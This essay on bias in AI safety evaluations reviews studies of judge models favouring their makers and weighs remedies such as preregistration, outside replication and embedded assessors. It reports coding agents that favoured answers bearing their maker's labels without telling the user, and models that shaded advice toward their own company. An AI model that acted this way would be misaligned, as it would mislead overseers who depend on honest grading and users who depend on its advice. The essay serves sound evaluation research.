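AI evaluations have a possible source of bias that drug trials lack, because an AI model can grade a test of itself. Multiple-choice tests need only an answer key, but deciding whether a model acted safely takes judgement. Paying people to read thousands of transcripts is expensive, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. If a company's model grades the company's other models too leniently, their danger scores will be too low, even if every employee wants an accurate result.

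Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of leniency in *AURA-Eval*. In their test, a model is given a risky situation and must choose its next action. In one scenario, a user has asked for the computer to shut down at midnight, but a video-editing program is still running and a warning says data will be lost. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, vote on whether the action is safe. For four tested models made by the same company as one of the judges, the team replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and regraded 250 answers.

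| Tested model | Rated safe by the original judges | Rated safe after the swap | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 76.4% | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 4.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 79.6% | 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 69.6% | 0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) |

Every interval includes zero, and even the largest difference is small compared with the 12.9-point gap between the closest leading and open-weight models. All four differences favour the maker, but that may be because DeepSeek is a stricter judge. The team made the swap only for models that shared a maker with a judge, so the figures can't rule this out.

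The design also limits how much one biased judge can change the score, because its vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20 per cent of answers, and the biased judge unfairly decides one in ten of those cases in its maker's favour, the score moves by 2 points. A company that uses its own model as the only grader doesn't have this protection.

Two other studies found that models favour their makers in some circumstances. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment.

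Favourability scores depend partly on how damaging a story is and how favourable a model is to companies in general, so Finke and Casper adjusted for both, much as Oostrom compared drugs within the same pair. Suppose company A's models score 0.60 for favourability on stories about A and 0.50 on other stories, while other companies' models score 0.52 on stories about A and 0.50 on the others. The partiality of A's models is roughly (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.52 − 0.50) = 0.08.

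On this scale, where 1 is the theoretical maximum, partiality was 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models. They also found none when models acted as judges, but they did not tell the judges which company's model had written each answer.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested how graders choose between answers when they see a model's name on each one. They took four answers to each question, all written by the same model, and randomly labelled them as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. They then asked coding agents to pick the best answer. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25 per cent of the time.

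On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 per cent of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26 per cent. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over Claude Opus 3 on general questions but treated the two equally on proofs. The labels were random, so differences in quality cannot explain these preferences. Beliefs about which model was more capable do not seem to explain them either, because the agents' choices did not match their own capability ratings. In the runs checked for disclosure, the agents never told the user that the labels had influenced them.

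Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Betley and colleagues also found that Claude models rated an AI crash as less likely when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than in another AI company. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's showed a slight bias against Google. The team had developed most of its tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than the others.

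These results are compatible. The graders in *AURA-Eval* and *Corporate Loyalty* were not shown who had made the model, and any favouritism was too small to detect. Those in *Value Leakage* were shown a name, and it affected how some of them graded. Hiding the maker's name is therefore an easy precaution, similar to blinding in a drug trial. It may not be enough if a grader gives higher scores to answers in its own style, as in Bansal and Maini's simulation. A company should therefore also use graders from other makers and have people check a sample.

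### Which remedies carry over

Registering danger tests in advance would be useful, but it would be easier to evade than registration in medicine. A company could record the model version, tasks, number of attempts, tools, grader and threshold before it started. But it could also run the test in an afternoon, see the score, and then register the plan that produced it, which is hard to do secretly with a drug trial that takes years and involves hospitals and ethics committees. Registration would therefore need an automatic log of every run, which the testing team could not edit. Some details, such as tasks about biological weapons, would also have to stay confidential.

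Replication by outsiders applies more directly to AI companies, because anyone with the same model and code can rerun a test without recruiting new patients. The obstacle is access, since only the company can provide the model before release, and safeguards may block the test afterward. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

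A third remedy is to place outside assessors inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is too late because a model may do harm while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends partly on the company's own monitoring. Embedded assessors could also see test runs that the company never published.

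#### Terms announced in October and November 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two assessors at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
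|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's September pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Within an agreed scope | On site, within an agreed scope |
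| Company's power over publication | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Six people from METR work at Anthropic, and six from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement closest to an audit of a developer's own tests, because Transluce staff will investigate how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

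OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

Redactions can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place, as happened in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Assessors can reduce the damage by stating how much the redacted material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, stated that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions except where noted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo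 publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Delayed publication is a greater problem for AI than for medicine, where a drug stays the same for decades. If a company releases a new model every two months and holds back a report on one for two months, many customers will have moved to the next model by the time the report comes out.

The assessors may have allegiances too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out owning shares in the company under assessment, but that rule would not address friendships. Even Bero and Grundy's narrow definition of a conflict of interest includes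 personal relationships. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could measure a sponsorship effect in danger tests by having the developer and an outside team run the same test on the same version of a model. They would need to do this for many tests and several companies, roughly as follows:

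1. Before any testing, a coordinator with no stake records which score each company has reason to want. Tests with no clear preference go into a separate group.
2. Both teams run the test with identical tools, attempts and computing budgets. Each then runs it again with whatever tools it thinks best, within the same budget.
3. A second outside team, trained by the developer's staff, also does the best-effort run. If its scores match the developer's while the untrained team's do not, skill is the likelier explanation.
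4. A system outside the company's control logs every run, including abandoned ones, and the coordinator compares the log with what each team reports.
5. Graders from several makers, with people checking a sample, score all the transcripts without knowing which team produced them.

The main result would be the average gap, measured in the direction the company preferred so that scores that are too low don't cancel out those that are too high. The identical runs would show whether the teams executed or reported the same plan differently, and the best-effort runs would show whether they differed in skill or effort.

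The number of tests needed depends on how much the gaps vary. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting an average gap of 5 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 45 independent tests, and detecting an average gap of 2 points would take about 280. Tests of the same model are not fully independent, so more would be needed in practice.

The coordinator could separate motive from skill more cleanly by adapting Murrie's experiment on forensic experts. The coordinator would hire contract testers and tell a random half that the client hopes for a low score and the rest that it hopes for a high one. Any systematic difference between the groups would come from what they were told, though hired testers may have less at stake than a company's own staff.

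Companies would have to agree to all this, and those that volunteered might be the ones with the least to hide. Their teams would also know that someone was checking, so they would probably be more careful than usual. A small gap would therefore not show that unobserved tests are equally reliable. The log might also be incomplete, since Brundage and colleagues judge that auditors cannot yet rule out serious deception by a company.
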